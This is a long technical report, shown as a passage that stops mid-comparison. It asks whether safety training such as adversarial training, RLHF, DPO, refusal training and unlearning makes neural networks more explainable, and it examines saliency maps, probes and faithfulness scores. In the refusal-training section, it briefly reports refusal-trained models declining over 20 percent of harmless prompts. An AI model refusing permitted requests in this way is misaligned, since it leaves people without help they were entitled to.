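# Does Safety Training Make AI Models Look More or Less Explainable?

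## The kinds of training, the instruments and the question

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers who want to know why a network gave a certain answer have to reconstruct it. They often use the network's gradients (how fast the output changes when part of the input or network changes) and its activations (the values each layer passes to the next). Explainability is, loosely, how well such reconstructions succeed. Safety training, which is any training intended to make a model's behaviour safer, changes the weights and therefore changes what researchers find when they examine the network.

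Two findings on this question seem to conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs give clearer pictures of which pixels influence their answers, so safety training seems to make these networks easier to read. Gao, Unal and colleagues found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) that classifiers made to forget a class of images often still carry that class in their activations, which makes their answers a poor guide to what they contain. But the two results concern different kinds of training and different measurements, and we need to define these before we can tell whether the findings disagree.

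### What each kind of training optimises

Adversarial training is a response to adversarial examples: inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change, often invisible to a person, that makes a network err. Ordinary networks withstand a good deal of random noise, but Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note that an attacker can find a harmful change for virtually any input that a network classifies correctly. The standard defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as

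$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $L$ for the loss, and $S$ for the set of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, which starts near the original image, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back whenever the total change falls outside $S$. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting network classified 46 percent of images correctly under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried.

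Language models go through a different sequence. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same prediction task on examples of good answers. The loss is the negative sum of $\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the tokens of the example answer, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for SFT of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

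Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score $r(x,y)$. The assistant then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the SFT version, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce unusual text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. The human labels are also noisy. The people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

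Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Let $d(y)$ be the log probability that the model gives to an answer $y$, minus the log probability that the reference model gives to it. For each prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

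$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can use the usual SFT method and add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, mixed 1,000 such pairs into 20,000 ordinary examples. Their two larger models then refused over 90 percent of harmful prompts, but also more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. OpenAI moved to a graded reward for GPT-5 in 2025, partly because a comply-or-refuse boundary is so crude. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe this reward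 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a helpful answer that clearly breaks the rules gets no reward.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen data, from a finished model. Its objective usually has a forget term for the material to remove and a retain term for everything else. Methods differ mostly in the forget term. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Gradient ascent raises the prediction loss on the unwanted text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text as the rejected response in a DPO pair that has no preferred response. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations for hazardous text towards random directions and holds those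 for harmless text in place.

Researchers agree less on what counts as successful unlearning. They often treat a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data as the "gold standard", but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two aims of unlearning: removing the effect of data from the model, and suppressing content in its outputs. A model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like Spiderman.

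None of these objectives includes a term that rewards a clear map of important pixels or a tidy internal structure, so any gain or loss in explainability is a side effect. That side effect may be more direct for some objectives than for others. The attack inside adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which many pixel maps also use, and RMU scrambles the activations that other instruments read. SFT, RLHF and DPO score only the model's output probabilities and don't directly constrain the computation that produces them.

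That freedom is large. For unlearning, *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proved that a model can match a retrained one on every output for the whole dataset and still differ from it in its internal representations. For example, rotating the activations that enter the last layer, and rotating that layer's weights to compensate, changes the representations but leaves every output the same.

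### The instruments

The input gradient is the oldest instrument used here. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed the gradient of a classifier's score for one class with respect to every pixel, which requires a single backward pass through the network. Displayed as an image, the result is a saliency map. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is $3x_1 - 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −0.5 for the second, so the map shows the first as six times as bright. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which is useful but imprecise, because the gradient measures only sensitivity to tiny changes. If the score stops rising once $x_1$ passes some threshold, and $x_1$ is already far above it, the gradient is zero, even though blacking out the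 pixel would greatly reduce the score.

A saliency map is one kind of attribution, a score given to each input part or internal feature for its share in an output. Zhang and colleagues measure another kind, a prompt word's contribution to a language model's answer, by removing the word and recording how much the log probability of the answer falls. If the average log probability per token is −0.2 with the word "Scotland" in the question and −2.2 without it (invented figures), the word's contribution is 2. An attribution has high faithfulness if it predicts how the output changes when someone changes the parts it names. As in the ceiling example, a map can fail that test even when its gradients are correct.

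A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. A researcher might collect activations for a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless prompts, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from the activations, but the model does not necessarily depend on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

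Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. If safety training raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a detector with the old threshold would start raising false alarms.

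After training changes a model, researchers can probe it again in two ways. A fixed probe is trained on the earlier version and applied unchanged to the later one, so it tests whether the information is still in the same place and form. A refitted probe is trained afresh on the later version, so it tests whether the information is there in any form a simple classifier can find. In the rotation example above, a fixed probe may drop to chance while a refitted one does exactly as well as before. But because a refitted probe learns from new labelled examples, it may succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model has kept. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a raw probe score is insufficient evidence after unlearning, because image features naturally separate classes.

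Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find properties without someone naming them in advance, as probes require. They address superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if they point 120 degrees apart, but activating one at strength 1 also registers as −0.5 along each of the others. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. For the word "bank" in a sentence about loans, the sum might contain a lot of a "finance" feature and a little of a "building" feature. People or another model supply those names after looking at which texts activate each feature. An SAE trained on a base model may fit the safety-trained version less well, so researchers have to choose whether to keep it fixed or refit it, as they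 do with probes.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour to a stated degree. For example, a good language model completes "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". To find the components responsible, a researcher can run the model on this sentence and on a version with the names switched, copy one component's activations from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes to "Tom". The researcher leaves out of the circuit any component whose replacement makes no difference. This is slow work, and Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) observed in *Interpretation Meets Safety* that most circuit studies of language models covered simple grammar or arithmetic, and very few examined real safety problems.

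This report covers explanations computed from a model's gradients and activations, not those the model writes in words, including the reasoning it prints before an answer. Written explanations are subject to the same training as the model's other outputs, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) cites evidence that they can be superficial or misleading. Judging them requires different tests.

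### Three questions in one

The claim that a model has become "more explainable" conflates three questions: whether its score on some instrument changed, whether its mechanism (the way it computes the behaviour in question) changed, and whether the score is now better evidence of what the model uses.

A hypothetical classifier shows how much the answers can differ. It decides whether a photograph shows a zebra by adding the outputs of two internal units with equal weight. One unit responds to stripes and the other to grass, which occur independently in the test photographs. A probe for stripes reaches an AUROC of 0.95 rather than 1 because the stripe unit is slightly noisy. Three possible effects of further training follow.

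| Effect of the training | Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Does the answer depend on stripes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| All the weight moves to grass | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
| The two units trade roles | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes, as before |
| All the weight moves to grass and the stripe unit gets less noisy | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |

In the second row, the score stays the same although the mechanism has changed completely. In the third, the fixed probe's score collapses although the classifier still adds stripes and grass together as before. (Trading roles makes no difference to how stripes and grass produce the answer, though one could still call it a change of mechanism.) The last row is the most worrying because the probe improves just as the classifier stops using what the probe detects, so anyone who followed only the score would report progress. Repainting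 the zebras without stripes and checking whether the answers change would expose the error.

The collapse in the third row is a metric artifact, meaning a change in an explainability score caused by something other than a change in how the model computes the behaviour being explained. Saliency maps can also have artifacts. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class score. Most classifiers compute probabilities only from the differences between class scores, so the probabilities stay the same. But a saliency map computed from a class score would then include the gradient of the added function, which could form any pattern. A map computed from the loss would not change, because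 the loss depends only on the probabilities. Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients, so this method cannot account for their clearer maps.

Training can also change the mechanism itself, as Tsipras and colleagues proved in one simple case. In their classification problem, one feature matches the correct label 95 percent of the time, and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. Ordinary training of a linear classifier combines the weak features and gets more than 99 percent of cases right, but a small attack on every feature at once pushes its accuracy below 1 percent. Adversarial training produces a classifier that is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack, because it relies on the single strong feature. An attribution that shifted from the many weak features to the strong one would reflect a real change in the classifier.

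Even so, a real change can make a model look more human without making it decide as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four adversarially trained image classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. The classifiers predicted an individual's choices with 48.6 to 51.3 percent accuracy, which is about chance, while the majority view of the other participants predicted them with at least 85 percent accuracy. On images designed to make other pairs of models disagree, the classifiers did better than chance but worse than the human majority. A person who sees a familiar outline in a saliency map therefore needs separate evidence to conclude that the classifier recognises the object in a familiar way.

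## Clearer saliency maps after adversarial training

A classifier has perceptual alignment if its gradient, displayed as a picture, resembles the object a person sees in the input. For a photograph of a dog, an ordinary classifier's gradient usually looks like static, while an adversarially trained classifier's gradient often follows the dog's outline. Whether the second classifier is also easier to understand depends on where the resemblance comes from.

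### How researchers noticed the effect

Tsipras and colleagues showed gradient pictures for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get recognisable pictures from an ordinary network. They reasoned that people ignore the tiny changes an attacker may make, so a network that learns to ignore them should rely on features closer to those people use. But their evidence for this consisted of pictures, and they called the experiments "only exploratory".

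A year later, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found a similar effect without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging a network's scores over many copies of the image with random noise added. They repeatedly changed a photograph's pixels to raise the score of another class. With an ordinary network this only makes the photograph grainy, but with the smoothed one the result looked like the target class. The resulting images were often incoherent, such as a "solar dish" that consisted of several overlapping dishes.

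The term "perceptually aligned gradients" now covers both this drawing ability and the single-gradient pictures of Tsipras and colleagues, but these are different kinds of evidence. A saliency map, like a single gradient, shows what the classifier is sensitive to in one photograph, while a long series of gradient steps shows what images it will assign to a class.

A classifier can produce clear maps without being very robust, so a clear map is poor evidence that a classifier is hard to fool. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 1 part in 255. Under an attack eight times as large, such a classifier got only 4.5 percent of images right, while one trained against attacks of that larger size got 47.4 percent. The gradient maps of the weakly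 trained classifier still followed the objects in the images.

Since 2025, much of the research on explaining networks has moved to internal features and circuits, including whether robust networks have less superposition, but work on saliency continues. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to construct altered images that change a classifier's answer.

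### Why distance and alignment coincide in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, began with a classifier that puts an input $x$ in one class if $w \cdot x$ is positive and in the other if it is negative. How far must $x$ move to change class? A change $e$ alters the score by $w \cdot e$. For a change of given length, the effect is largest when $e$ points along $w$ or directly against it, and its size is then $\|w\|\,\|e\|$. An attacker has to cancel the whole score, so the distance to the boundary is

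$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|}.$$

Now consider the saliency map. The gradient of $w \cdot x$ with respect to $x$ is simply $w$. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an input and the gradient of a score $f$ as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

which for this classifier is the same expression as the distance. Both equal $\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For an image of fixed length, then, the boundary can only be further away if the gradient lies closer to the line through the image, and a gradient that does so looks more like the image (or its negative).

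The image $x = (2, 0.2)$ has one bright pixel and one dark one. With $w = (1, 3)$, the score is 2.6 and $\|w\|$ is about 3.16, so the distance is 0.82 and the cosine is 0.41. The saliency map shows the second pixel as three times as bright as the first, roughly the reverse of the image. With $w = (1, 0)$, the distance is 2.0, the cosine is 0.995, and the map shows only the first pixel. Both classifiers give $x$ the same label, but the second is harder to attack and its map looks like the input, even though the calculation uses no information about objects or human vision.

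Adversarial training may move a classifier from the first case towards the second by correcting a tilt in its boundary. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that ordinary training leaves the boundary tilted towards directions in which the data hardly vary. If most inputs differ in the first pixel and very little in the second, $w = (1, 3)$ is tilted in this way, and an attacker can cross the boundary with a small change to the second pixel. Kim and colleagues found such a tilt in small networks trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and stronger attacks during training reduced it further.

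### Where the link weakens

The equality breaks if the classifier adds a constant $b$ to its score. The distance becomes $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$, but the gradient and the alignment don't change. With $w = (1, 3)$ and $b = 5$, the distance in the example rises from 0.82 to 2.40, but the map matches the image no better than before.

Having more than two classes causes another difficulty because the nearest boundary depends on the difference between two classes' gradients, whereas a saliency map usually shows one class's gradient. Most image networks are also linear only in patches. Within a patch, the network behaves like a linear classifier with constants added, but the gradient and the constants change at the patch's edge, and an attack may well cross it.

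Etmann and colleagues measured how much of the link remains. They trained 16 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a standard ImageNet network at seven strengths of robust training. They penalized the squared length of the loss gradient, which also makes networks harder to attack, instead of using adversarial training. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the alignment with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find.

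On ImageNet, networks with a higher median distance also had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, the median alignment also rose with the median distance, but levelled off. For individual images, an estimate of the distance correlated strongly with the alignment within a single MNIST network, but there was no visible correlation within an ImageNet network.

The ImageNet median can rise even if the two quantities are unrelated from image to image, because alignment ignores the sign of the product of image and normalised gradient. Etmann and colleagues point out that this product had a median near zero, so it was negative for about half of the images. The median alignment goes up whenever these products spread out in both directions, which does not require every gradient to resemble its own photograph. Alignment also depends on how a file encodes the image. In a digit on a black background,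 for instance, the black pixels are zeros and add nothing to the product, even if the network uses the absence of ink there.

The penalty seems to have made the ImageNet networks more linear as well as more robust. Etmann and colleagues derived an upper bound on the estimated distance, with one term for alignment and one for the added constants. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the alignment term grew from under 55 percent of the bound to almost 85 percent. Its share fell on MNIST, where the networks were already close to linear at the start.

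### The shape of the attack budget

Clear maps often have few bright pixels, and that has a separate cause. A small change $\delta$ to the input raises the loss by about $\delta \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the worst attack changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which increases the loss by about $\epsilon(|g_1| + |g_2| + \dots)$. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) shows that adversarial training with a small $\epsilon$ is therefore approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient values.

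Such a penalty favours gradients with many zeros. The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have length 5, but the absolute values of their entries sum to 7 and 5, so the second has a smaller penalty. If the budget limits the overall length of the change instead (an L2 budget), the penalty is $\epsilon\|g\|$, which is the same for both.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks, a close relative of adversarial training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that balances small gradients against low complexity. With a per-pixel budget, gradient size is measured as the sum of absolute values. They also tested deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and larger per-pixel budgets again gave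 sparser gradients. In a separate experiment, training with an L2 budget did not raise the sparsity score they used. Some of the maps' clean look therefore comes from the designer's choice of attack rather than from robustness in general.

### Gradients and the surface of natural images

Sparsity alone can't explain why the remaining bright pixels trace the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation based on the data manifold. Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels, and the manifold can be pictured as a thin, curved surface containing them, in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Some small changes, such as a slight turn of the dog's head, keep a photograph on this surface, while others, such as added static, move it off.

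The gradient at a photograph splits in the same way, into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ that runs along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Suppose we add faint random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel. The output then changes by an expected square of about $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If we keep only the part of the noise that leaves the surface, the figure is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

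$$\frac{\text{squared change from off-manifold noise}}{\text{squared change from all the noise}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The left side measures how sensitive the classifier is off the manifold relative to its overall sensitivity. The right side is the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the first coordinate runs along the manifold, the share is 16/25, or 0.64. If training reduces the second coordinate to 1, the share falls to 0.1. A classifier that is much more robust off the manifold than on it must therefore have gradients that lie almost along the manifold.

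This identity holds for any smooth function, so it doesn't explain why robust training would have such an effect. Srinivas and colleagues offer an informal explanation. A penalty on the gradient falls equally on $g_{\text{on}}$ and $g_{\text{off}}$. The classifier needs some of $g_{\text{on}}$, because photographs of cats and dogs differ along the surface. But training can remove $g_{\text{off}}$ without losing accuracy, because no training photograph lies off the surface. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of this step.

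A gradient along the surface could still highlight the grass behind the dog. Srinivas and colleagues separated the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the class, from the distractor, the part that is independent of the class. They proved that an ideal classifier, one that outputs the exact class probabilities, has no gradient on the distractor. They hypothesised that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie on the signal. In one test, they placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

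They also trained series of CIFAR-10 networks at increasing strength, using gradient penalties, smoothing and adversarial training. To estimate the surface they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, which gave 128 on-manifold directions among the 3,072 pixel values. All the methods produced the same three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Perceptual alignment |
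|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, then rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

Training for more robustness therefore improves the maps only up to a point. Beyond that point, the classifier also stops responding to changes that turn one kind of object into another, and the maps get worse again.

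Srinivas and colleagues computed the alignment scores in these experiments without human raters. They compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can be used to compute the direction that makes an image more probable. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in an older image network and generally matches human judgements. The diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier. Its direction covers the background as well as the object, but by their theorem the ideal classifier's gradient would leave out any background unrelated to the class.

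Earlier work by Kim and colleagues is compatible with this account. When they attacked networks on three datasets, the altered images stayed closer to a generative model's approximation of natural images if the network had been adversarially trained. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) is less encouraging. It takes the region of inputs that a network treats as one class and compares its main directions with those in which natural images vary. The directions matched no better than chance for ordinary networks, and only slightly better for the most robust ones. A network's gradients may therefore follow the surface at real photographs even though most of the inputs it would classify as a dog look nothing like one.

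### From a familiar picture to an explanation

The case for calling these classifiers more explainable runs as follows:

1. After adversarial training, the saliency map looks more like the object in the photograph.
2. If the map looks like the object, the classifier bases its answer on the parts that the map highlights.
3. Those are the parts a person would use, so someone who looks at the map understands why the classifier gave its answer.
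4. Therefore the classifier has become more explainable.

The first premise is well supported, within the limits of budget and strength described above. People also notice the difference. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. On a five-point scale, the students' average agreement that a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary classifiers and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. Their average agreement that they trusted the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. These gains are large, but they only bring the ratings to about the midpoint of the scale.

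But the ratings are not evidence for the other premises. The students judged how convincing the maps were and weren't asked to predict what the classifier would do. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier got 80.5 percent of unaltered images right and the ordinary one 90.9 percent, so trust rose even though errors on these images roughly doubled. The adversarially trained classifier did far better under attack, but a map of one photograph doesn't show that. Adversarial training also made the maps less stable by one measure, which compares changes in the map with changes in the output, on all three datasets that Bhusal and colleagues used.

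The second premise is false as a general rule. An edge detector can produce a recognisable outline of a dog from a photo without using a classifier. Kim and colleagues give a more realistic example, guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient. It produces sharp images, but later analysis found that it partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's output.

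Randomisation checks can expose such methods. In one version, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the map each time. If the dog is still visible in the final map, the map can't be showing what the network learned. In another, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. According to Gong and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues introduced these checks in 2018 and found that several popular methods were insensitive to the model or the data.

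Gong and colleagues ran both checks on plain gradients from adversarially trained networks. The maps grew less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised, and they looked blank once all layers were random. This is good evidence that the maps depend on the trained weights. The blankness is weaker evidence, because Gong and colleagues attribute it in some cases to uniformly small values, and rescaling might reveal a pattern. The label check is harder to interpret, because the network trained adversarially on shuffled labels gave the same answer to every image, so its gradient was zero everywhere. A more demanding check would be to see whether a network that had memorised the wrong labels still produced maps that looked like the objects.

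A saliency map that passes these checks depends on the network's weights, but it can still highlight the wrong parts of the input. Deletion and insertion scores, which the next section covers, test for this more directly.

For the third premise, Gong and colleagues provide a rare comparison with human attention. They used photographs of 200 kinds of birds, together with records of where experts looked when they identified them. They then measured the overlap between the top 5 percent of pixels in the gaze record and the top 5 percent in the saliency map. Two random selections would overlap by about 5 percent. The table shows the results for plain adversarial training with an L2 penalty on the attack, and for a variant that uses the gaze records during training:

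| Strength of adversarial training | None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with gaze, plain (%) | 33.4 | 32.9 | 33.5 | 34.2 | 31.8 |
| Overlap with gaze, trained on gaze (%) | 33.4 | 35.1 | 38.7 | 42.6 | 50.6 |

Plain adversarial training had almost no effect. The small rise at 1.0 is within the range of the other fluctuations, and at the strongest setting the measure was below its starting point. The second row shows that the measure can change when training targets it, although accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points at the strongest setting. Gong and colleagues conclude that networks make decisions about complex images differently from people, and that features may still be useful even if they differ from the ones experts look at.

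This result comes from one dataset and one type of network, with no error bars, and a per-pixel budget might give a different result. Gaze is also an imperfect record of what a person relies on, since an expert may look at a bird's head and still take in its shape. But if adversarial training generally made classifiers attend to the same things people do, one would expect at least some upward trend here.

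### The gradients did change

Defenders of these maps can fairly reply that the adversarially trained network's map is cleaner because the network really is less sensitive to scattered pixels. The maps for both networks are computed the same way, as plain gradients, whereas guided backpropagation gets a sharper picture by changing the computation.

Some evidence supports the stronger claim that the sensitivity moves to the right places. Gong and colleagues also used artificial images in which they knew which region distinguished the classes. After adversarial training with a per-pixel budget, the share of highlighted pixels that fell in that region rose from 16 to 31 percent, and the share of the region that the map covered rose from 44 to 65 percent. The maps still missed about a third of the region, and the images were far simpler than photographs.

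*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* adds that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation, because the attack used in training depends on them. This holds for a map of the loss, which training constrains because the attack follows the loss gradient. But a map of a single class score can still be manipulated, because the trick of adding the same function to every class score works on a robust classifier too. A map of the difference between two class scores avoids the problem, because the added function cancels.

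The reply therefore refutes the claim that clearer maps are merely a metric artifact, at least for maps of the loss, but it does not support the argument from resemblance. The ordinary classifier's noisy map was also a correct gradient, and it accurately showed that the network reacts to faint patterns all over the image. Adversarial training produced a network whose sensitivities are easier for a person to look at, which does not establish that they account for its answers.

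## Whether attribution maps become more faithful

A saliency map that resembles a dog explains a classifier's answer only if changing the highlighted pixels affects the answer as the map implies. Several groups have tested this on adversarially trained classifiers, and their results conflict, partly because most of the tests are also affected by how confident or robust a network is.

### Two conditions for faithfulness

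Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a tolerance $\xi$ and a set of interventions, meaning specified changes to a model's input or activations. An attribution has to meet two conditions:

1. Agreement: the scores predict the effect of the interventions. If an intervention changes the output score by $\Delta$ and the attribution implies a change of $\hat\Delta$, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
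2. Validity: training has prepared the model for the interventions, either by including the altered inputs or by regularising the model's response to them.

An attribution can therefore be faithful for one kind of change and not for another. In the earlier example of a score that stops rising once a pixel is bright enough, the zero gradient correctly predicts the effect of dimming the pixel slightly, but not the effect of blacking it out. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods generally fail on agreement in this way, because they measure the effect of small changes, while people usually want to know what would happen without a feature.

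Methods that blank out parts of the input measure faithfulness directly, but they tend to be invalid. A classifier that was never trained on photographs with grey holes may change its answer because of the holes rather than the missing content. Adversarial training prepares a network only for small alterations to an image, so it doesn't make blanking valid.

### How researchers score a map

The Deletion score blanks pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and averages the probability that the network gives to its original answer along the way. The Insertion score starts from a blank image and restores pixels in the same order. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, write them as

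$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_y(x_{-s}), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_y(x_{+s}),$$

where $f_y$ is the probability of class $y$, $x_{-s}$ is the image without its $s$ top-ranked pixels, and $x_{+s}$ is a blank image with only those pixels restored. A faithful map should have a low Deletion score and a high Insertion score. If blanking four regions in turn takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, Deletion is 0.2. If a worse map puts the regions in an order that gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, Deletion is 0.575.

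Two other scores compare the map with a box a person has drawn around the main object. In the Pointing Game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. The stricter localisation score uses a second box, drawn around the map's bright area. The map succeeds if the boxes' overlap is more than half of the total area they cover. Both scores assume that the network relies on the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and fail.

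In remove-and-retrain, the researcher blanks the chosen pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on these images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on images with blanked pixels, their unfamiliarity can't explain a fall in accuracy. But its accuracy depends on what it can learn about the label from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

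### Twelve ImageNet networks

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison. It covered five network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, plus two networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. For each design, it used 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both versions classified correctly, each with one marked object that filled no more than half of the frame.

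The study tested nine attribution methods in three groups. Three methods use gradients with respect to pixels: the plain gradient, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph) and SHAP (which estimates a pixel's contribution across many combinations of present and absent pixels). Two methods, CAM and GradCAM, combine the activations of a late layer into a coarse heatmap. The other four hide or blur parts of the image and build a map from the network's response.

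| Group of methods | Pointing Game and localisation | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | Adversarially trained better | Adversarially trained better | Ordinary better |
| Late-layer activations | No significant difference | Adversarially trained better | Ordinary better |
| Hiding or blurring | No significant difference | Adversarially trained better | Ordinary better |

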